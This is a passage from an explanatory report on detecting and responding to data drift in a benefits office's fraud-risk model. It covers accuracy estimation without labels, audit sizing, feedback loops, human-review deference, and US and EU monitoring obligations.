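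This evidence applies less directly to an agency that stays in one place, because most of the comparisons were between states or cities. California and Puerto Rico probably differ more than one benefits office changes from year to year. In the published example that follows one dataset over time, on health insurance coverage in 2010 and 2017, concept shift accounted for only 13% of the 6.4-point loss. The 87.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often drift at the office would be concept shift, but it is a strong reason not to assume that P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

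### Estimating accuracy from the scores

Since labels come late, researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without them. The simplest uses the model's own scores. Suppose the office treats any score above 0.5 as a prediction that the application is incorrect. If the scores are calibrated, a score of 0.97 gives a 97% chance that this prediction is right, and a score of 0.12 gives an 88% chance that the opposite prediction is right. The average of these chances is an estimate of accuracy. For four applications with scores of 0.03, 0.12, 0.40 and 0.97, it is

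(0.97 + 0.88 + 0.60 + 0.97)/4 ≈ 0.86.

The method assumes that the scores are still calibrated after the shift, and an earlier section explained why they may not be. On ordinary days, the office's income-only model is right about 86% of the time, and the estimate matches. After the form triples every income, the estimate rises to about 91%, while actual accuracy falls to about 21%.

The method does well when the assumption holds. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, tested it on artificial data with covariate shift and found that it beat more complicated estimators in many cases, though which estimator was best depended heavily on the case. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a shift amplifies the biases in a model's own outputs, and proposes combining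 those outputs with the predictions of a separate foundation model. That could help the office if the second model didn't make the same mistakes, but it might well make them if it also read 4,200 euros as a monthly income.

### Reweighting old cases

Another approach starts from old applications with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble the new applicants. The weight for an application with features X is the density ratio,

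w(X) = P_new(X) / P_old(X).

If the share of applicants with incomes under 1,000 euros doubles from 16% to 32%, each old application from that group gets a weight of 2, and every other one gets 68/84, or 0.81. The estimated error rate is then

0.16 × 2 × 20% + 0.84 × 0.81 × 5% ≈ 9.8%,

which is the correct answer from the first section. With many features, the office can't count groups like this. It can train a classifier to tell old applications from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an old application a probability c of being new, its weight is c/(1 − c).

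Reweighting assumes that P(Y|X) hasn't changed, so it would miss the effect of the rule about partners' incomes. Like reweighted conformal prediction, it also needs old cases that resemble the new ones, and the estimate can be unreliable when there are only a few. If a group grows from 1% to 50% of applicants and the office has 1,000 labelled applications from before the change, the ten from that group each get a weight of 50. The estimate is then only about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted applications.

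*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its method uses the weights to recalibrate the scores for the new mix of cases, then estimates performance from the recalibrated scores. In 2025 slides on the method, Kivimäki reports tests on more than 900 combinations of dataset and model, all from US census data. The method gave the best estimates of accuracy and two other measures. Kivimäki also warns that it has no guarantee of working under concept shift or for inputs outside the range of the reference data. Several of the researchers work for NannyML, a monitoring software company, so independent tests would be useful.

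An independent study by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested ordinary reweighting on shifts with different causes. It used a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one test, subscribers really listened less. In another, a simulated fault replaced the listening records of half the subscribers with zeros. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted leavers who did leave with the share of actual leavers the model identified.

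| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when behaviour had changed. After the data fault it was worse than assuming nothing had happened, because it treated active listeners with missing records as people who had stopped listening. Optimal transport matches each new case to an old one and assumes that the recorded features have changed but the outcome has not. It works for faults like this one but fails when behaviour changes. Since both kinds of change can produce the same inputs, the office has to find the cause before it can choose an estimate.

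Once the office knows the cause, it can use a better method, proposed by Leest and colleagues, which is to reproduce the fault in old labelled data. The office could triple the incomes in its held-back applications, score them again and count the mistakes. It would find out the same day that accuracy had fallen to about 21%. If the mix of applicants had also changed, it could reweight the cases as well, using features the fault didn't affect.

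In tests on 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, this combination estimated accuracy with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. The researchers introduced the faults and told the method what they were, so real faults would be harder to handle. In a 12-week example with the music service, the method missed a sharp loss of performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The simulated faults hadn't caused that loss, and the study doesn't establish what did. True outcomes arrived after 37 days, so a company that relied on the estimate would have learned of the loss more than five weeks late.

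### Models trained to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) present Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It tests, without estimating accuracy, whether a shift is likely to be harmful. The method rests on the idea that the training data determine a model's answers for some inputs and leave them open for others. If the answers for the new cases are open, it should be easy to train a second model that is just as good on the training data but gives different answers on the new cases.

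The method works as follows at the office:

1. Take a small batch of new applications without known outcomes, say 50.
2. Train a model of the same type as the deployed one to fit the training data and to contradict the deployed model on the batch. Each application in the batch gets a weight of only 1/51, so that fitting the training data comes first.
3. Remove the applications on which the two models disagree, and train another model to contradict the deployed one on the rest. Stop after five models.
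4. Record the share of the batch on which any of the new models disagreed.
5. Repeat all of this for 100 batches of old applications that the models haven't seen. Raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of the old batches.

Another version replaces the share in step 4 with entropy, which is high when the models' averaged prediction is close to an even split. On heart disease records from different hospitals, this version detected the shift in 45% of trials with 10 patients, 88% with 20 and 100% with 50. The best existing method detected it in 15%, 51% and 98%. A test that works on such small samples would suit an office that wants an answer within a day.

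Detectron assumes covariate shift, so it can't detect a change in the rules. It may also miss a shift when every model of the chosen type makes the same mistake, as the ensemble of linear models did at 4,200 euros. A second linear model's output would match that of the office's own, so Detectron would not flag the form error.

The models lost a lot of accuracy on all three datasets in the main experiments, so those results can't show whether Detectron ignores harmless shifts. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tests this for a related method, D3M. D3M draws many plausible versions of the model's final layer and measures how much they disagree, so it avoids retraining and doesn't need the training data after launch. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. Its performance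 hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms.

D3M was less dependable with small samples. On the heart disease records, its average detection rate was 38% with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and the results varied widely from run to run. The comparison with Detectron seems to give D3M an advantage, because D3M allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures are identical to those in the original Detectron paper, which allowed 5%.

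In 2026, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues adapted the idea to tabular foundation models. Their method briefly retrains the last part of the model so that its predictions on a new batch differ from its original ones, while it still fits some labelled cases. If retraining achieves both easily, the method raises an alarm. With the better of two foundation models, it flagged at least 99% of the batches in six of the seven harmful shifts, and 71% in the seventh, which used heart disease data.

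It still gave many false alarms on the harmless shifts, flagging nearly every batch of the shifted bank marketing and diabetes data with either foundation model. Nguyen and colleagues explain why no monitor that uses only features can avoid this. If the relation between features and outcomes is fixed, accuracy falls only when more cases land in the region where the model makes mistakes, and the monitor cannot locate that region without labels. They also place concept shift, pure base-rate shift and engineering errors outside the method's scope, which excludes both the partner rule and the faulty form.

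These methods can help the office decide which alarm to look into first. But each one produces misleading estimates for some of the shifts that a benefits office should expect, and the office can't tell from an estimate whether it is misleading. The office has to check some outcomes to find out whether the scores have become wrong.

### How many cases to audit

The office can pick recent applications at random, have staff establish whether each was correct, and compare the results with the model's predictions. If the true error rate is p and the office wants to estimate it within a margin m in 95% of samples, it needs about

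n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

applications. For an error rate of 10%, that is 139 for a margin of five percentage points and 865 for a margin of two.

An audit of 139 applications can reveal a severe failure such as the faulty form, but not a moderate decline. Suppose the error rate was 7.4% before the shift. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 9.8%, the office would need to audit about 800 applications, even if it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and knows the earlier rate precisely.

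Small groups need their own samples. Among 139 random applications, only about 22 would come from people with incomes under 1,000 euros. If the model is wrong about 20% of them, the margin of error for that group is about 17 percentage points. The office can audit extra applications from this group, as long as it gives each one less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

The sample must also reflect current applicants. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that audits 90 men and 10 women every month because 90% of its patients used to be men. The model gives false alerts for 7 of the 90 men and 2 of the 10 women, or 9% overall. If 90% of patients are now women, the true rate is about 19%, but the audit will still show 9%. (The paper gives these rates as 9.8% and 23%, which don't match its counts.) A drift alarm is useful here even when accuracy seems stable, because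 it is a reason to redraw the audit sample.

The office should start auditing before anything goes wrong, so that it has an error rate to compare later results with. Checking three random applications each working day would cover 139 in a little over nine weeks. A continuing audit can also detect changes that might never trigger an input chart, such as the partner rule. The staff who check the applications should not see the scores, since someone who sees a score of 0.97 may keep looking until they find a mistake.

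### People the model did not flag

An office that investigates only high-scoring applications learns how many of its flags were wrong, but not how many incorrect applications it missed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the model's output determines which cases get a label. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) explains that medicine has long had the same problem, under the name verification bias. If doctors order a biopsy only after a positive test, nobody finds out how many patients who tested negative had the disease.

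Suppose the model flags 60 of 1,000 applications in a week, and investigators find that 36 of the 60 are incorrect. The investigators' results would be the same whether the other 940 included 20 incorrect applications or 120. A shift that lowered scores would be especially hard to notice, because the office would investigate fewer people and might find problems in a larger share of them, which could look like an improvement.

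The office also audits 80 of the 940 unflagged applications at random and finds that four of them, or 5%, are incorrect. Each audited application represents 940/80, or 11.75, so the model missed an estimated 47. Together with the 24 wrong flags, it made about 71 mistakes in 1,000 applications, an error rate of 7.1%. If the office pooled the 140 applications it had checked, it would count 28 mistakes and get an error rate of 20%, because flagged applications are heavily overrepresented among them.

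The 5% is based on only four cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 12.3%, and the number missed could be anywhere from 13 to 116. If the office wants a better estimate, it should spend most of its audit budget on people who weren't flagged. These people have given no cause for suspicion, so checking the documents they have already sent is much easier to justify than visiting their homes.

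### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even a complete set of outcomes can be misleading if staff act on the predictions. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days of discharge. Doctors can schedule a follow-up appointment for a high-risk patient, which may prevent the return and make a prediction that was right at the time look wrong.

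Suppose that 40 of every 100 flagged patients would return without a follow-up, and that a follow-up halves the risk. If doctors schedule one for 20 of the 100, 36 patients return. If they come to trust the model and schedule one for 80, only 24 do. A chart of the share of flagged patients who return would show a steep decline, although neither the patients nor the model has changed. Any follow-ups for patients whom the model calls low-risk cause the opposite error, because fewer of those patients return and the model looks better than it is.

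The hospital can deal with this by assigning follow-ups at random for some patients and comparing predictions with outcomes separately in each group. If that isn't acceptable, it can use its ordinary records and adjust for each patient's chance of getting a follow-up. The adjustment works only if the records contain the reasons for the doctors' decisions, and if similar patients sometimes got a follow-up and sometimes didn't. If every patient above a certain score gets one, the hospital can't tell from the data what would have happened to those patients without it.

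The hospital also has to choose what to measure. Feng and colleagues compare monitoring the average accuracy of positive and negative predictions, monitoring it within chosen groups, and checking that predicted risks aren't too extreme for any kind of patient. The stricter checks can detect a problem sooner but are harder to interpret, because an alarm may concern a very small group or a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

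The problem is worse for pretrial risk scores, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date, and few people would accept detaining defendants at random to measure a score's accuracy. A court can much more easily test reminders by sending them to randomly chosen defendants.

The benefits office's case is simpler because an investigation doesn't change whether a form was correct when it arrived. But if a caseworker sees a high score, phones the applicant and corrects the form, the final record will make it look as if the application was correct and the model was wrong. The office should keep a copy of each form as the model scored it, and judge the prediction against that copy.

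## Responding to an alarm and meeting official duties

A drift alarm can have several causes, and each needs a different response. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shopping site that uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and where page visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, which needs no action. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger customers behave, which calls for retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, which requires a software fix. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check error logs, campaign dates and market news to find the cause.

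A benefits office should look first for a data or software fault, then for a change in who applies, and then for a change in law or circumstances. A fault usually takes hours to find, whereas showing that applicants' outcomes have changed requires audited cases and often takes weeks. The later checks also depend on the records being correct. If recorded incomes are three times too high, comparing this month's applicants with last year's is pointless. If the office mistakes a fault for a real change and retrains the model, it builds the fault into the model.

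### Telling the causes apart

To check for a fault, staff compare the values the model received with the original forms and with documents such as payslips. If a fault affects a fifth of applications, a random sample of 20 will include at least one affected case 99% of the time. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is only 18%, so staff should also check the applications that contributed most to the alarm. A CUSUM chart gives an approximate start date, and staff can check the record of software changes around that date.

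When staff find a fault, they should correct the values and recalculate the chart. If the corrected points fall back inside the limits, the fault explains the alarm. If they don't, or if the records matched the documents, the applicants themselves have probably changed.

The next check is whether similar applicants still make mistakes as often as before. Suppose 12% of applications scored around 0.12 used to be incorrect. Auditing about 60 recent applications with similar scores gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. If the rate of mistakes is unchanged at every score level, only the mix of applicants has changed. If the odds of a mistake have changed by the same factor at every level, a base-rate shift is likely. If mistakes have become more common only among couples, the new rule about partners' incomes may well be the cause.

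The office should still ask its legal staff about recent changes on the first day, because that takes one phone call. It should also run this audit whenever a relevant law changes, even without an alarm, because the inputs may look the same as before.

Naveed and colleagues found that existing monitoring approaches largely automate detection, but that investigation and response still depend heavily on people. None of their 94 sources covered a whole system, from incoming data to the decisions that use the scores. Someone at the office therefore has to know both the form and the model, or at least know whom to call.

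### Reopening decisions after the form error

Suppose the form that asks for quarterly income goes live on a Monday, and nobody acts on the alarm until the end of the week. The office sends everyone who scores above 0.5 to an investigator, normally about six people a week. This week it sends about 935 of 1,000.

The office should stop using the scores at once. Staff then compare a few forms with payslips, find 4,200 euros recorded for someone who earns 1,400, and see that the new form went live on the day the change began. They divide the recorded incomes by three and recalculate the chart. It returns to normal, so the new form is enough to explain the change, without richer applicants or a new law.

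Repairing the form protects only future applicants. To find everyone already affected, the office should search by form version rather than by high income, since some tripled incomes look plausible. Staff can then divide each recorded income by three and rescore the person. Because earnings can vary from month to month, the result may not be the income that the law counts, so staff should ask for the exact figure from anyone whose entitlement depends on it.

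With corrected incomes, about six of the 1,000 still score above 0.5. The office should release any payments it has withheld from the roughly 929 who no longer do, then cancel their pending home visits and demands for documents. Next, a caseworker who wasn't involved the first time and can't see the old score should reopen refusals and penalties that followed from an investigation. The office should also write to the people affected and explain the error.

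If caseworkers also used the faulty income field to check entitlement, they may have wrongly refused people for earning too much, including people the model never flagged. The office has to trace every decision that used the field.

How many decisions need reopening also depends on how the office uses the scores. If it investigates the 20 applications with the highest scores each day, and everyone used the faulty form, it still picked the right 20 because their order didn't change. If only the version for old phones was faulty, the office investigated some of that version's users needlessly and missed some applications that deserved a check, because the inflated scores pushed them out of the top 20.

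### Choosing a response

| Response | When it is right | How it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hold single unusual cases | A few applications look wrong and the rest look normal | People wait for money they need |
| Send all cases to staff | The scores are unreliable and staff have time | A backlog delays everyone |
| Move the threshold | The scores still rank applicants correctly, but the office flags too many or too few | It can hide a fault, and it becomes wrong once someone repairs the fault |
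| Recalibrate | The ranking is right but the probabilities are too high or too low | A biased sample of outcomes produces a biased correction |
| Retrain | The relation between features and outcomes has changed, and the office has enough recent outcomes | The new model may learn a fault or a temporary change |
| Return to an earlier model | The trouble began with a new version of the model | The earlier model's weaknesses come back |
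| Switch off | The office can't tell which scores are safe to use | The process that replaces the model may be slower or less accurate |

Holding individual cases works for the fault that affects two phone users a day. But if the whole office used the faulty form, a check that holds every income over 3,000 euros would stop about 168 of the 200 applications each day. Sending all 200 to staff would take 100 hours a day at half an hour each, which is the work of about 14 full-time caseworkers.

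Moving the threshold is quick, but it can fail once the input error is fixed. With tripled incomes, the office could get back to one flag a day, and flag the right person, by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99993. If the office kept that threshold after the form was repaired, the model would flag nobody.

Recalibration suits a base-rate shift if the office estimates the new base rate from a random audit. In the earlier audit example, 60% of flagged applications were incorrect, but only about 8% of all applications were. An office that used 60% as its base rate would make every score far too high.

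Retraining on faulty data does lasting damage. If the office retrained its model entirely on tripled incomes, the slope would fall to a third of its old value:

log-odds = −4.8 + 0.00067 × income.

This model gives accurate scores as long as the form stays faulty. After the form is repaired, an applicant who earns 1,400 euros gets a score of 0.02 instead of 0.12, and one who earns 2,400 gets 0.04 instead of 0.5. The office would clear almost everyone, and its investigators would notice only that they had fewer cases that week.

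Even when the model should be retrained, the office may not have the outcomes it needs. At three random audits a working day, collecting 1,000 outcomes takes 16 months. After the rule about partners' incomes takes effect, the office might switch the model off for applicants with partners and keep it for single people, whose outcomes the rule doesn't affect.

Returning to an earlier model helps only if the new model caused the problem. After the form error, the old model would receive the same 4,200 euros. To go back, the office must also have kept both the old model and the program that prepared its inputs.

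Switching the model off is the safest choice when the possible harm is serious and the cause is unknown, but only if the office has already decided who can order it and who will do the work instead. Amsterdam stopped its project without establishing the cause. For the form error, the best response is to switch the model off briefly, fix the error and produce new scores.

### An experiment on retraining, alerting and rolling back

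Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested whether a program that chooses among three responses does better than one that simply retrains. Their program retrains only when three conditions hold:

1. A detector has found a change in the model's errors.
2. The true outcomes are known for at least 70% of the planned training cases.
3. Accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.

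If the detector finds a change but another condition fails, the program alerts staff and keeps the old model running.

A retrained model then has to pass a trial, which software engineers call a canary deployment. The new model handles a fifth of the cases until 300 of their outcomes are known, and then all cases until another 600 are known. The program switches back to the old model if the new one is more than three percentage points less accurate, if the new one does worse than always guessing the most common outcome, or if the inputs become corrupted. If it switches back because of corrupted inputs, it doesn't retrain until 200 clean cases in a row have arrived or a time limit has passed.

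To replace the old model permanently, the new one also has to win on the cases that only one of them got right. If the new model was right on a of these and the old one on b, the program requires

(a − b)/√(a + b) ≥ 1.

With 100 such cases, 55 to 45 is just enough. This is weak evidence by the usual standards of statistics, which the researchers acknowledge.

The program was tested on 13 streams of data. Eight were public datasets on subjects such as flights, weather and insects, and five were versions of these with artificial changes. Each outcome became known 800 cases later. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. The penalty for retraining was measured in wrong predictions. The penalty for an alert was 5% of that for retraining, and the penalty for returning to the old model was 20%.

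The researchers expected their program to do best in every case, but it did not. When retraining cost the same as one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was to retrain either on a fixed schedule or whenever the detector found a change, with one tie on a stream that had no drift. The program beat both of these policies and never retraining on four streams, but only when retraining cost at least as much as 41 to 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream. When it cost more than roughly 960 to 1,980 wrong predictions, never retraining was better.

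An agency can estimate its own ratio. If retraining and testing take 140 hours of staff time and each wrong prediction wastes two hours, the ratio is 70, which is within the favourable range for one of the four streams. Counting the harm to wrongly flagged applicants would lower the ratio, because it would increase the loss from each mistake.

The trial did badly because it rejected many new models that would have helped. When Sadeghian and colleagues removed it, along with the option of going back, results improved on 11 of the 13 streams at the low retraining cost. The program's clearest advantage was that it retrained far less often before the artificial changes had happened. On one stream, it retrained twice per run in that period, compared with 17 times for retraining at every detection.

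The researchers describe adapting to corrupted data as "an error rather than a repair", and in their test on subtly corrupted data the program often returned to the old model, as intended. However, it made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than the policy of retraining at every detection, in a stream of roughly 540,000 cases. This seems to contradict the advice against retraining on faulty data, but the corruption lasted until the end of the stream. A model that learned from corrupted data therefore never had to handle repaired data, which is when the benefits office's retrained model would fail.

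In another stream, a real change followed temporary corruption. There the program made about 200 more correct predictions out of 45,000 than a model retrained at every detection, but it did worse than retraining when the researchers repeated the test with a different type of model. So the experiment gives little support for automatic rollback as a protection against bad data.

The program would also be slow at the benefits office because it waits for outcomes three times, once before retraining and once in each stage of the trial. If outcomes take three months, the waiting alone takes nine. In the experiment, all mistakes counted equally and every outcome was eventually known, neither of which is realistic for an office that investigates only some applicants. The useful parts for an agency are probably the three conditions for retraining and the rule against retraining while inputs are corrupted,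 both of which a person can apply.

### Human review as a fallback

Several of these responses assume that staff can take over from the model. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that fraud examiners tend to rely too much on risk scores and to look for familiar kinds of fraud. The paper recommends that agencies test how people use a tool as well as whether its model is accurate. The argument is plausible, but the paper reports no measurements to support it.

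Results from other settings differ. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

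*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more hopeful result from a child welfare hotline, where a real software fault had produced wrong inputs for a risk model, much like the office's faulty form. Call workers were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the family, which probably helped. A caseworker who sees only a score and an income of 4,200 euros has less reason to doubt either.

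An office can measure how much its reviewers defer to the model's scores. It could mix old applications with known outcomes into the normal work, give some of them false high scores, and count how often reviewers agree with those scores, provided that no real applicant is affected. Deference would also show up in ordinary statistics after the form error. Only about 15% of the flagged applications would really be incorrect, so if reviewers still confirmed 60% of flags, as in the earlier audit example, many of them would be following the score. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score should reduce deference, though it takes longer.

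Staff may also be unavailable. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that his agency no longer had the resources to keep a person involved. Rojas was talking about AI agents and network security, not decisions on benefits, and an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection took the opposite view at the same event. Still, an office that introduced its model to save staff time is likely to have the same problem. If it has moved the 14 caseworkers elsewhere, it cannot rely on sending all cases to staff. The office should test this fallback for a day each year and count how many applications staff process.

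### What official texts require

US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Systems that decide eligibility for benefits or detect fraud in government services are presumed to be high-impact. Having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself exempt a system.

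Agencies must design their monitoring of such systems to detect "changes to the context of use or associated data". This wording covers input drift without naming it. The memorandum doesn't prescribe a statistic, an alarm threshold or a schedule, so an agency could comply with control charts or with something much weaker. Agencies must also train the people who use the system, provide a fail-safe where practicable, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

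Agencies had 365 days to document these practices, so the deadline passed in April 2026. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance because meeting it would obstruct critical operations, and must recertify the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer approves them, though they should follow the practices where practicable. A pilot like Amsterdam's, which affected real applicants, might therefore have been exempt from the full requirements.

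The main duties in the European Union haven't taken effect yet. The EU AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, which probably includes the office's model. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor its performance after launch, following a documented plan. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An office that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

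The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An office that launches its model in 2026 and makes no significant design changes could run it for almost four years before these duties apply. The exemption could discourage an office from redesigning a model that needs it.

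The same regulation removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Since July 2026, the regulation has also let organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias, but only under strict conditions and when other data won't do. This could help an office check whether a new threshold harms one group more than another.

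NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists data, model and concept drift as reasons why AI systems may need more frequent maintenance than other software. The framework is voluntary, and it sets no drift limits that an agency could use in a monitoring chart.

Practitioners still lack that kind of detail. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), drew on 87 papers and three workshops, which included experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from universities and industry. Participants agreed that organisations should monitor AI after launch, but the report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as at an early stage. It lists several unsolved difficulties, including detecting drift, keeping logs across scattered systems, sharing information about incidents and hiring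 qualified staff. How often to monitor and how much to automate are also open questions. The report concentrates on generative AI, so some of these gaps are smaller for a model with a few numerical features, for which factory methods already exist.

### Records an auditor should ask for

Since the official texts leave the method open, an auditor has to judge the monitoring from the agency's own records. These are the most useful:

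- The original form, the values the model received, the score, the model version and the threshold for each application. The auditor can pick 20 old decisions and ask staff to reproduce the scores.
- What the caseworker decided, when, and whether they had seen the score.
- The dates of every change to the form, the software that prepares the data, the model and the relevant law, with a note of who checked the effect on the scores.
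- The reference data or stored totals behind each chart, the reasons for leaving out any days, and every change to the limits. An office that widens its limits after each alarm will soon have no alarms.
- Every alarm, including false ones, with the cause staff found and the time they took. An office that expects five false alarms a year would have none in only about one year in 150, so an empty log suggests that nobody was running the charts.
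- The results of random audits, including audits of people the model didn't flag.
- The reasons for each response, the alternatives staff considered, who approved it and what happened to the error rate afterwards.
- A list of everyone affected by each fault, with the date on which the office reopened each decision, corrected it and told the person.
- The results of the latest test of the manual fallback.
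- For a purchased model, the contract terms that give the agency access to logs and oblige the supplier to report changes.

The agency also has to keep these records long enough to cover investigations and appeals. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. If an investigation takes three months and an appeal takes another six, an office that deletes its logs after six months will lose the evidence before the appeal ends.
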